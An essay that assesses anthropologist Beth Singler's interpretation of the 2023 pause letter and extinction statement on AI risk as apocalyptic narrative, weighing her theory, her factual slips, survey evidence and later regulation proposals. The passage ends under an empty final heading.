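# Beth Singler on the 2023 AI extinction-risk statements as apocalyptic narrative

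## The 2023 statements and Singler's comments on them

In spring 2023, two non-profit organisations published statements on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and many people in the field signed them. In March, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter (the pause letter) whose signatories wanted AI companies to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement (the extinction statement) that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Before 2023, mostly a small circle of philosophers and technologists had such worries. By that June, the worries had made newspaper headlines and the British prime minister had responded to them.

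Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion at the University of Zurich, reads warnings like these as a recent form of apocalyptic narrative, a story in which the present order is about to end, usually with a judgement on the present and often with a better world afterwards. She has written little directly about the statements, mainly a two-page 2023 essay and a passage in a 2025 chapter. Most of the theory behind her comments is older than the statements, and she gets a few details wrong.

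### The pause letter

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write common safety protocols, and outside auditors would check them. Other AI research could continue. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

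They ask whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones, develop nonhuman minds that might one day outsmart and replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. Only the first two worries are fairly ordinary. The notes are similarly mixed, with a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models next to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The word "extinction" does not occur in the body of the letter. The last paragraph is cheerful, with the promise of a flourishing future and "a long AI summer" if society gives itself time to adapt.

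The institute dates the letter to 22 March, but the public launch came a week later. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Montreal research centre Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March. Popular Science counted over 1,100 notable signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By August 2026, the institute's count had reached 31,810.

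In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute said that the embargoed text had reached social media too early and that someone had maliciously added false names to the list of signatories before the institute was ready to publish it widely. The institute also said that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) reported that the institute's founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

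### The TIME article and the extinction statement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the online forum LessWrong and has long written about the dangers of AI, responded to the pause letter in TIME magazine that same March. He had declined to sign it because he thought it asked for far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by states. Singler and Eiviler (2025), in *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, quote a passage that became notorious, in which Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement is building a large cluster of AI chips, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

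The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* two months later. It holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The whole statement is 22 words long. The center explained in a short preamble that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hoped a succinct sentence would open up discussion. It also wanted to create common knowledge, so that experts who took these risks seriously would know how many others did too.

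Much of the statement's influence came from its signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern neural networks, are listed first. The names below theirs include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Bill Gates. Goudarzi (2023), reporting for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the day of release, counted more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified each signature by email or personal contact, and no leader from Meta signed.

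Bengio signed both documents, but they differ in ways that bear on Singler's argument. The pause letter contains a demand with a deadline and an addressee, while the extinction statement only ranks the risk and proposes no measure. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose training runs a pause would have halted, signed the extinction statement. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* observed that nobody had imposed the moratorium by then.

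The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reports that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and said his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". A few months earlier, the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction from AI.

### Singler and her texts

Before turning to AI, Singler studied new religious movements, scholars' term for young or unconventional religious groups. Her curriculum vitae lists a Cambridge doctorate on the Indigo Children, whom New Age believers regard as a generation with special spiritual gifts. In February 2016 she took a research post at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge and began ethnographic fieldwork (observation, participation and interviews) among AI technologists and experts. She has been assistant professor in digital religion(s) at Zurich since October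 2022.

In August 2016 Singler gave a conference paper in Belfast that compared hope and distress in "Transhumanist and Apocalyptic AI Groups". (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death.) She had her reading of AI doom almost seven years before the statements, so she did not invent it to fit them. But she used the statements as a new example of something she already believed, and did not study the signatories to see whether her reading held for them.

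The texts that matter here are these:

- 2019: "Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism", an article in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. It is a study of a transhumanist conference and of LessWrong, and the main source for her theory of AI apocalypticism.
- 2023: "How I Stopped Worrying and Learned to Question the Apocalyptic AI", the two-page essay. It opens with the extinction statement and makes a case for the skills of people who study or practise religion.
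- 2024: *Religion and AI: An Introduction*, a book with twenty case studies of how religious people reject, adopt or adapt to AI, and of the religious side of AI culture itself.
- 2025: the chapter with Kristina Eiviler, a postdoctoral researcher in Zurich. It is a survey of Singler's own publications from 2022 to 2024, and it comes back to the extinction statement and the TIME article.
- July 2025: Singler's talk *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, for the Sea of Faith Network, a British group that discusses religion as a human creation. She speaks there about AI "Doomers" and "Boomers" and about where she herself stands. She names neither statement.

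Campbell and Cheong (2023), in *Thinking Tools on AI, Religion & Culture*, gathered short reflections by women scholars in response to the alarm that followed Hinton's departure from Google in early May 2023. The editors thought that white men, most of them alarmists, dominated the coverage. They asked each contributor for 500 to 1,000 words of questions and principles. Singler's piece is an invited comment in that format, which partly explains its brevity, and it has no fieldwork or data of its own. She cites a headline from 6 June, so she finished it at least a week after the extinction statement came out.

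Singler's recorded comments are mainly on the extinction statement, and her press and broadcast remarks from 2023 add little on either statement. The *Los Angeles Times* quoted her in an article on religion and AI that Singler (2023) noted on her website on 6 March, before the pause letter existed. In Marketplace's *For many, AI is a religious experience* (2023), a radio interview of 9 August, she talked about existential fears and "godlike AI", and worried that such language hides the people who make the decisions. Vernon (2023), in *AI: Simulation or inspiration?*, interviewed her for the *Church Times* of 1 September and wrote, in his own words, of a "doomster" culture that overlooks what is already happening. Singler gave the example that people talk a lot about jobs that AI might take and very little about the badly paid workers who currently pretend to be AIs. She mentions neither statement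 in either interview, and her 2023 essay does not mention the pause letter. A keynote she gave in Oxford in November 2024 had "Pauses" in its title, in a list of ways of rejecting AI, but the title alone is weak evidence of her opinion.

### The vocabulary

"Apocalypse" comes from the Greek for an unveiling. In everyday English it means a catastrophe, but in the study of religion an apocalyptic story usually also has a hopeful half, in which God overthrows the oppressors and the righteous inherit a new world. A secular version can keep both halves. For example, Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a techno-utopian dream in which technology repairs a broken world and a body that is bound to die.

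"Millenarian" comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. Scholars use it for any group that expects an imminent and total transformation of society, often for the benefit of a chosen few. "Eschatology" is a broader term for teaching about the last things, the end of the world or of history. A church can have an eschatology without expecting the end this century.

The term "existential risk" has no religious origin. It means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Possible sources include asteroids, engineered diseases, nuclear war and AI. In the 2023 essay, Singler defines the term more narrowly as the risk from "fully sentient" artificial general intelligence, for which she gives "superintelligence" and "the Singularity" as other names. Artificial general intelligence usually means a system about as capable as people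 at most tasks, superintelligence one far more capable than any person, and the Singularity a point after which machines improve too fast for people to follow.

A system could be dangerous without sentience, the capacity to feel or experience anything, and neither statement uses the word. In the 2025 talk, Singler herself warns that people use the three terms interchangeably although they differ. The essay's definition makes the signatories' worry sound more like the *Terminator* films than the statements they signed do.

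### Errors of dating and naming

Singler's comments on the statements also contain some plain slips. In the essay she lists three newspaper headlines as responses to the extinction statement of 30 May. Two of them, from the *Daily Mail* of 31 May and *The Times* of 6 June, appeared after the statement, but the *Daily Star* headline is dated 19 April, almost six weeks before it. Either she got the date wrong or the paper was reacting to something else (the pause letter had come out three weeks earlier). This slip matters little, since the tabloids did run frightening headlines that spring.

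The confusion in the 2025 chapter is worse. Singler and Eiviler write that Yudkowsky's TIME article responded to public calls for a pause in AI development, but the call they quote is the extinction statement. They call it a "pause letter" and give the date and signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement, while their footnote gives the address of the Future of Life Institute's page. Yudkowsky was answering the real pause letter, since the extinction statement came out two months after his article. The chapter's list of signatories repeats the 2023 essay almost word for word, so the passage may have been carried over from the essay into a paragraph about the other document.

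Because of the mix-up, a reader who relies on the chapter alone would conclude that Sam Altman had called for a halt to his own company's training runs, which he did not do by signing the extinction statement. The mix-up also makes it unclear which document the passage's sharpest criticism is aimed at. Singler and Eiviler write that the "pause letter" embodied criti-hype, the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about the technology it criticises. The name and the footnote match the Future of Life Institute's letter, but the quotation, the date and the signatories match the extinction statement.

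The extinction statement is the more likely target, because it is the only one they quote. The charge would also need a different defence for each, because the pause letter's signatories wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", whereas several of those leaders signed the extinction statement.

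## How Singler fits the statements into older apocalyptic patterns

Singler took most of the theory behind her reading from her 2019 article in *Zygon*, which she first presented as a keynote at a conference on AI and apocalypse in Bedford, England, in April 2018. She builds on the work of Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who gave the other keynote.

### Geraci's account

Geraci used the term "Apocalyptic AI" for a set of ideas in popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He argued that these books borrow their structure from ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as the Book of Revelation. Moravec and Kurzweil divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. They are unhappy with the body because biological brains learn slowly and then die. They expect a glorious new world of computation, which Moravec imagines spreading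 through the universe as a "Mind Fire". They think people will enter it by uploading their minds into machines, much as the righteous in Revelation rise in new bodies. Evolution or technological progress takes the place of God in their story.

Geraci's story ends well, at least for people who upload their minds. Singler kept his comparison and extended it to people who expect machines to ruin us. She calls the two moods existential hope and existential despair. In her 2025 talk, she described a spectrum between them and said that her own place on it shifts with the issue. She thought she might be close to the Doomers on the damage that machine-written text does to human knowledge.

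### Anxiety, prophecy and "mind out of place"

Singler calls her method an "anthropology of anxiety". The researcher looks for incidents of fear, describes the forms the fear takes and asks which parts of the surrounding culture shaped them. One of her examples comes from the Druze, a Middle Eastern religious community that believes in reincarnation. A Druze child who is afraid of water may explain that he drowned in an earlier life. An outsider who does not know about this belief will misunderstand the fear, and Singler thinks people need the same kind of background to understand fear of AI.

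She also collected Twitter reactions to an October 2018 video of a humanoid Boston Dynamics robot leaping over obstacles. People said they were scared, often as a joke, and many referred to science fiction. One asked whether anybody remembered Skynet, the AI that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films.

Singler thinks hope grows out of anxiety too, since people who long for bodies without pain are unhappy with the bodies they have. She sees a similar dissatisfaction in Kurzweil's promise that uploading our brains to the cloud will make us funnier, sexier and better at music. This is plausible, but if optimists and pessimists are both anxious, it is hard to think of a strong opinion about the future of AI that would count against her theory.

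In Singler's account, a prophet criticizes how people live now and tells them what to do about it, whether to escape a disaster or to bring on a better world. She therefore cares less about whether a prediction comes true than about its moral commentary and the action that follows. She counts giving money as one such action. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and some of its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective causes. Singler compares this pledge to a tithe, the tenth that believers traditionally gave to the church.

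Singler adapts an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas to explain why AI in particular makes people uneasy. Douglas connected taboo and fear with "matter out of place", such as soil on a pillow rather than in a flower bed. Singler proposes that AI is "mind out of place", and that people become anxious when they perceive a mind where they do not expect one. Ghosts and Frankenstein's monster trouble us in a similar way, because they are neither properly alive nor properly dead. The idea explains unease about the jumping robot better than it explains the concerns of Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who had worked on neural networks for decades before signing the statements and were used to machines that learn.

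### A conference and a forum

Singler's example of existential hope is a two-day conference at an old British university, run by a philosophical society that undergraduates had founded and that she does not name. It took place in March 2016, since one speaker remarked on AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol while it was going on. The society's Facebook group had 681 members, and about 60 people came to the conference. Most were young white men studying philosophy or technical subjects, and there were about four men to every woman.

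Singler joined the discussion group for complete newcomers, although she already knew the ideas. One speaker, whom she calls E, wanted to use technology to phase out suffering in all sentient beings and to make people happier from birth. He told the audience, many of whom were starting academic careers, that they should not just write journal articles. Other speakers expected our descendants to leave Earth in bodies we might not recognise as human. Singler sees this expectation as a version of the resurrection of the righteous, with new technologies in the place of God.

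In the newcomers' group, Singler said that the society's search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded rather like talk about a deity. The others strongly denied it. She kept her interpretation and wrote that such groups draw on religious language "perhaps unconsciously". She may be right, but the conference provides little evidence beyond the resemblance to settle the disagreement.

Singler studied existential despair on LessWrong, where she mostly read without posting ("lurking"). She used the forum's own 2016 survey to describe its members. Respondents' average age was 28, and 2,021 gave their sex at birth as male and 393 as female. Of those who answered the question on religion, 84.2% held no religious views. But only 29.9% said they came from families without religion, so many probably met religious ideas at home.

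Her main example from the forum is Roko's Basilisk. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to ending suffering would have a reason to punish everybody who had known it might exist and had not helped to build it. It could punish even the dead, by running simulated copies of them. Hearing the argument would therefore put a person in danger, which is why it is named after the mythical creature that kills or petrifies anyone who looks at it. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers. The ban helped to make the Basilisk famous.

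The evidence for a religious pattern is much better here than at the conference, because forum members noticed the pattern themselves. Some said they had heard the same thing in Sunday school. Others thought of Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that believing in God is prudent because unbelief risks an infinite loss. Singler had already written about the likeness in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's*, which treats the expectation of a Singularity with a will of its own as implicit religion, something that works like a religion although nobody involved calls it one.

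The Basilisk is a strange choice of evidence about AI doom in general. It was one member's post, the forum's founder suppressed it, and Singler worked from copies years later. The claim that it caused psychological damage is Yudkowsky's, and she does not report talking to anyone who suffered it. Roko's machine also punishes people out of concern for the greater good. The usual worry about superintelligence involves no judgement or hell, only a machine that does not care about us or pursues a goal that leaves no room for us.

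Singler's whole argument in the article is thus based on two cases, both years older than the 2023 statements. Singler (2026) also lists fieldwork in the United States and Japan in her curriculum vitae, but does not use it when she comments on the statements. She has interviewed Yudkowsky for a documentary on the fortieth anniversary of the first *Terminator* film. According to Singler and Eiviler, he told her he had no interest in "soft" science fiction of that sort, which does not support the idea that films shaped his fears.

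### Where the pattern comes from

In *Deus in Machina*, an interview for Farsight, a magazine about the future, Singler said that futurism draws on a predominantly Western European and Protestant form of religion and merges evangelical eschatology with transhumanism. She thinks this happens by "epistemic osmosis", in which people who speculate about the nature of reality or the purpose of humanity turn to centuries-old ideas, often without noticing.

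Singler also pointed to a chapter by Geraci and Stephen Kaplan about Hindus who place AI in the Kali Yuga, the last and worst age of the world. They expect Kalki, the final incarnation of Vishnu, to come at the end of this age and restore the world, and some think AI could be Kalki.

Singler makes a similar argument in her 2024 book. Lemasters (2024), in *Beth Singler Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes her view that transhumanists reject religion but adopt its "rhetoric, narratives, tropes, and eschatological frameworks". Singler also wrote that existing eschatologies have influenced communities working towards highly advanced AI.

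Some people in the book are openly religious about AI. AI and Faith's *Review and Response for Religion and Artificial Intelligence by Dr. Beth Singler* mentions Theta Noir, a movement whose members want to celebrate a future "superorganism born of code". Nobody needs to argue that Theta Noir borrows from religion unconsciously. The secular cases are harder, because a resemblance to religion can be inherited or can arise when two groups face similar questions, and the idea of "osmosis" gives us no way to distinguish them.

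### The Millerites

Singler's favourite historical comparison is with the Millerites, followers of the American farmer and Baptist preacher William Miller. Miller calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return around 1843. After that prediction failed, his followers settled on 22 October 1844, and some farmers among them left their crops in the fields. When Christ did not come, many believers gave up, while others reinterpreted the date. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of one of the surviving groups.

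In 2019 Singler used the Millerites, whose movement split and partly collapsed, as an example of what happens when prophecy fails. She cautioned that anyone who only checks whether the prediction came true will miss what the prophets were saying about their own society. She also did not fully equate an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest in the field decline, with a failed prophecy.

In her 2023 essay for Campbell and Cheong, Singler uses the Millerites who neglected their farms to illustrate how people who expect the end see nature as granted by God and then start to take it for granted. She thinks that believers who know this flaw in their own apocalyptic traditions can recognise it in talk of existential risk.

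The comparison with the Millerites suits existential hope better than existential despair. The Millerites stopped work because they expected to be saved. Speakers at the 2016 conference described Earth as disposable because our future lay among the stars, and Singler noticed that they skipped over the environmental problems. Someone who builds power-hungry data centres now, believing that superintelligence will repair the climate later, also resembles a Millerite farmer. The signatories of the pause letter, by contrast, wanted more work on present-day regulation and safety, and did not expect to be rescued. Singler and Eiviler come close to conceding the point in 2025, when they compare both AI hype and existential risk concerns with movements that awaited "utopias 'just around the corner'".

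### Comparing the statements with the pattern

The table below compares the wording of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and the Future of Life Institute's pause letter with five features of apocalyptic narrative drawn from Singler's 2019 article. The comparison applies her theory but is not her own finding, because she has not gone through the two statements feature by feature.

| Feature | Extinction statement | Pause letter |
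|---|---|---|
| A predicted end | A "risk of extinction", with no date or probability | Possible "loss of control of our civilization", raised as a question |
| A judgement on the present | Only implied: the risk is not yet a priority | Laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" |
| A call to action | Make the risk "a global priority" | Pause for six months, write safety rules, regulate |
| A better world afterwards | None | "A flourishing future with AI" |
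| A god-like agent | None | "Nonhuman minds" that might "outsmart, obsolete and replace us" |

Neither text predicts a catastrophe by a set date, as the Millerites did. Both describe catastrophe as a possibility, and the only deadline, in the pause letter, is for the pause. The texts may still resemble religious prophecy, which is often conditional too. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but the people repent and the city survives. A Religion News Service essay observes that religious and AI warnings both usually contain an "if" clause, which offers an escape to believers who keep the faith or to a humanity whose machines share its values. Still, a millenarian group expects a total transformation soon, and signing either text does not commit anyone to that belief.

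The extinction statement lacks the last two features. Its signatories list AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, neither of which is much like a god, and they offer no paradise for survivors. Almost any serious warning has the other three features. If you replace "AI" with "asteroids", the sentence still contains a possible end, a hint that we are neglecting it and a call to act. It would be odd to call an astronomer apocalyptic in the religious sense for giving such a warning.

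The material accompanying the sentence contains somewhat more of the apocalyptic pattern. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, which describes the risks as "important and urgent". In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb. The release also quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer's remark that "the world would not be the same". The press release, which the signatories did not sign, is closer than the sentence to a story about the end of an age.

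The pause letter fits the older pattern better. Its signatories promise a flourishing future, and they describe AI as "powerful digital minds" that even their creators cannot understand or reliably control, which fits "mind out of place" very well. But the letter differs from the pattern on both points. In Revelation the new world comes after the catastrophe and because of it, whereas the signatories expect to flourish only if the catastrophe does not happen. Their future has shared rewards and time for society to adapt, but no chosen few or new bodies. Their machine minds are powerful and mysterious, but people build them, a regulator could stop them, and they do not judge anybody.

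The full apocalyptic pattern can be found by looking beyond the two statements. Thelot lists six stages of a millenarian story (a corrupted world, prophecy, tribulation, mortal danger, rescue and utopia) and finds all six in talk about AI. However, Thelot does this by combining different people's beliefs. The belief that our bodies are flawed and the promise of escape from them come mainly from optimists such as Kurzweil, and the danger of extinction from the Doomers. Some writers do hold both sets of beliefs, so Thelot did not invent the combined story. It belongs to the wider culture around AI, which Singler studied in 2016, and only parts of it appear in the 2023 statements.

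The older patterns therefore fit the pause letter better, but Singler wrote mainly about the extinction statement, which she called "a single sentence, but so full of apocalyptic portents". She could fairly answer that a portent is only a sign, and that readers who have grown up with Revelation and *The Terminator* will supply the rest of the story. That claim would need evidence from readers. The closest evidence in her 2019 article is the Twitter reactions to a jumping robot, which predate both statements.

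## What Singler thinks the statements do to public debate

Singler's 2023 essay ends with a claim about power. She thinks the story people tell about AI affects who gets to make the rules for it. The claim takes up only three sentences of her piece for Campbell and Cheong, and it is easier to test in steps:

1. People who warn of existential risk tell a story in which AI is a "god-to-come".
2. In this story, only "certain voices" can placate and control the god.
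3. The same voices ask for regulation under their own guidance, in a form that cannot upend contemporary capitalism.
4. The economic order behind AI therefore stays as it is, and the public hears only one of the story's possible endings.

Singler gives no examples here. Earlier she names Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Demis Hassabis as signatories of the extinction statement and writes that "prominent and charismatic voices dominate the conversation", so she probably has people like them in mind. But she doesn't cite any proposal for regulation or describe any of the other endings.

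### The god and its keepers

The word "placate" fits the two statements badly. Believers placate a god because they cannot stop it from existing, whereas the signatories of the pause letter wanted companies not to build such an AI, or at least to wait. Roko's Basilisk would be a god that people might placate, but neither statement describes anything like it.

The academic literature gives Singler better support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases in September 2024, and at least two of the three read each paper. Many of the papers define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and tend to assume that machines will acquire these qualities without explaining how. The reviewers found "an almost messianic confidence" in some papers. They also found a few exceptions, including an article by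 Singler. The review leaves out books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place, so it is better evidence about academic writing than about what the signatories believe.

The idea that only certain people can control AI is harder to find in the statements. The pause letter's signatories wanted auditors and regulators from outside the companies, and the extinction statement's signatories did not say who should be in charge. But a reader who sees the heads of three leading AI companies among them could easily conclude that the people building these systems understand the danger best and should therefore handle it.

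Bareis and colleagues describe another way a warning could give its author authority. Many of the papers they read contain numerical forecasts, such as a 5% chance of human-level AI within a few years. They think such numbers look objective and make an author seem like an expert who can calculate the future. This is plausible, but they studied the papers and not the readers, so they cannot say whether anyone trusts the numbers.

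### AI Ethics and AI Risk

Singler sees a growing split between two camps, which she calls AI Ethics and AI Risk. People in AI Ethics work on algorithmic bias, misinformation, chatbots that make things up and job losses from automation. People in AI Risk worry about a future catastrophe. She places many adherents of TESCREAL in the second camp. TESCREAL is Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's acronym for a bundle of related movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

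Singler thinks the extinction statement worsened the tension by making its signatories more visible. Some gave interviews, which AI ethicists derided for ignoring the ethicists' research on actual harms. She compares this quarrel to a division in some religions between believers who work in the here and now and those who await a time of tribulation, the rapture or the arrival of a god. She thinks the two camps now even imitate the verbal violence of religious disputes.

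I don't think anyone who followed the quarrel online would dispute the violence, but the rest of the comparison is less exact.

Many AI ethicists reject the belief in an AI apocalypse, and Bareis and colleagues note that some critics regard the idea of uncontrollable AI as scientifically unfounded. Their dispute with those who warn of extinction is therefore unlike the one between religious believers who run a soup kitchen and those who watch for the rapture, who usually share a creed and disagree about what to do in the meantime.

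The camps also overlap. The pause letter's signatories asked about propaganda and jobs before asking about losing control of civilisation. When Hinton left Google, the *Guardian* headline that Campbell and Cheong cite was about his warning over misinformation. Singler also uses apocalyptic language for a harm on the AI Ethics side when she writes that blind trust in generative AI would bring an era "genuinely apocalyptic for information".

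### Headlines and the Terminator

Singler thinks the public knew this kind of story long before the statements. For decades newspapers have printed pictures of scary robots, such as the T-800 from the *Terminator* films, and front-page headlines about a coming "robopocalypse".

Singler interviewed Yudkowsky for her BBC Radio 4 documentary on *The Terminator*, which also features Gale Anne Hurd, the first film's producer, and Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology at University College London. In *I'll Be Back*, Singler (2024) credits the film with giving us "a vocabulary and a vision for the dangers" of AI. The imagery has lasted, and in September 2026 Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, introduced an NPR discussion of killer AI in cinema by saying that these works "feel more real than ever".

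But the signatories did not choose the pictures, and a person can take existential risk seriously without imagining a robot with a gun. The pictures and headlines matter to Singler's argument only if they change what readers worry about.

### Distraction from present harms

Many critics in 2023 thought talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and that the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

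Singler is cautious about what the statements do to public debate. She and Eiviler write of "potentially harmful accounts that can obscure immediate ethical concerns", but their example is the story of an "AI race" between countries, not extinction. They say only that the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article might push our stories about AI towards fear and anxiety.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at Singler's university, tested the stronger claim with three online survey experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short lead texts, all about existential risks, all about immediate risks or all about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York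 Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be, although not every study included all three questions.

| Study | Participants | Effect of existential-risk headlines on views of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI seemed more capable of causing them (+0.18 on a five-point scale) |
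| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Their impact seemed smaller (−0.42 on a ten-point scale), just short of significance after correction for multiple tests |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No significant change in likelihood or impact |

The headlines did make people more worried about catastrophe, raising AI's perceived capability to cause it by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on the five-point scale. But every group in the June study still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. The May result is the only hint of distraction, and it disappeared in the larger study three weeks later. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich news release that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

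The finding also went against the apparent sympathies of at least one researcher, Hoes. She called the long-term threats "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, according to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post that defends the warnings.

The experiments are limited because five sober headlines are a weaker exposure than months of tabloid front pages, and everyone in the control group had already lived through 2023. But the control group worried at least as much about bias and job losses as about extinction, which suggests that the warnings had not already crowded out other worries.

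Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI governance, reach a compatible conclusion from the opposite starting position. They complain that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and report that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The public does not seem to be captivated by one story.

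Singler could reply that ordinary readers do not make regulations. Neither group of researchers measured what ministers, journalists or funders pay attention to, and a warning might distract these people even if it does not change the public's priorities.

### Criti-hype and self-serving regulation

Bareis and colleagues think something like this has happened. They write that the narrative of catastrophic AI is creating "political lock-in effects", and give several examples:

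- In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement's warning in a speech to the European Parliament.
- In October 2024, Bengio became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- The Center for AI Safety helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable.

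These examples come from the introduction to their paper, and the review of 81 papers did not test them. They are good evidence that the warnings reached politicians, but lock-in is a much stronger claim, and California's governor rejected the bill. The bill also fits Singler's argument poorly, since a law that makes companies liable hardly lets them guide their own regulation. More strangely, Bareis and colleagues say that the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk into US policymaking, although they call Andreessen an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop faster.

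The pause letter is also evidence against the idea of self-serving regulation, because its signatories asked the companies to stop. The extinction statement isn't evidence either way, since it proposes nothing. Its company signatories may have wanted rules that suited them, but showing this would require evidence from their lobbying.

The charge of criti-hype depends less on regulation. When the head of an AI company says that AI could end humanity, investors may also infer that his company makes something extraordinarily powerful. Even a sincere warning can work as an advertisement in this way. However, criticism is criti-hype only if the claims it spreads are inflated, and Singler and Eiviler do not say which claims are. AI has become far more capable since 2023, so the signatories' expectations of rapid progress are now harder to call inflated than their fear of extinction is.

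Singler's argument about capitalism is stronger. The pause letter's signatories blamed a race between laboratories, but they wanted to slow the race and did not propose to change who owns the laboratories. In a paper in the Karlsruhe and Fribourg review, Leggett offers a different story, in which the corporate market is already an out-of-control superintelligence that manipulates people and whose only goal is a return on capital. Few people would learn of this version from either statement. But leaving capitalism out of a 22-word sentence is not the same as protecting it, and a treaty on nuclear weapons would also leave it out.

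### The calls to slow down in 2026

The events of 2026 are a better test of Singler's claim about regulation than the 2023 statements, because people inside the companies made concrete proposals.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This counts mostly against Singler, because the signatories wanted governments to be able to slow down the work that pays their salaries. She is right, though, that the people who get listened to are still largely industry insiders.

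The same is true of a resignation in September. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, backed him and put the chance of human extinction this decade above ten percent. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, said that competitive pressure keeps the companies building. Marks's explanation makes the economic order part of the problem, which Singler's account would not lead us to expect. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball) nevertheless maintains that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity.

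Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the hardest case for Singler's argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Governments could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training counts against Singler, because a government that can stop Anthropic's training runs is not under Anthropic's guidance. But Amodei helped set the terms of the debate, and he opposes a general pause. His company could keep selling AI under the rules he proposes, as Singler would predict.

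Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Sacks, a venture capitalist, shares Singler's suspicion but is not asking anyone to upend capitalism. His charge shows that the suspicion has spread well beyond scholars of religion, but it is not independent evidence that the suspicion is correct. Such evidence would have to show that the rules would hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, for instance because a rich company can more easily afford the tests.

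### Singler's remedy

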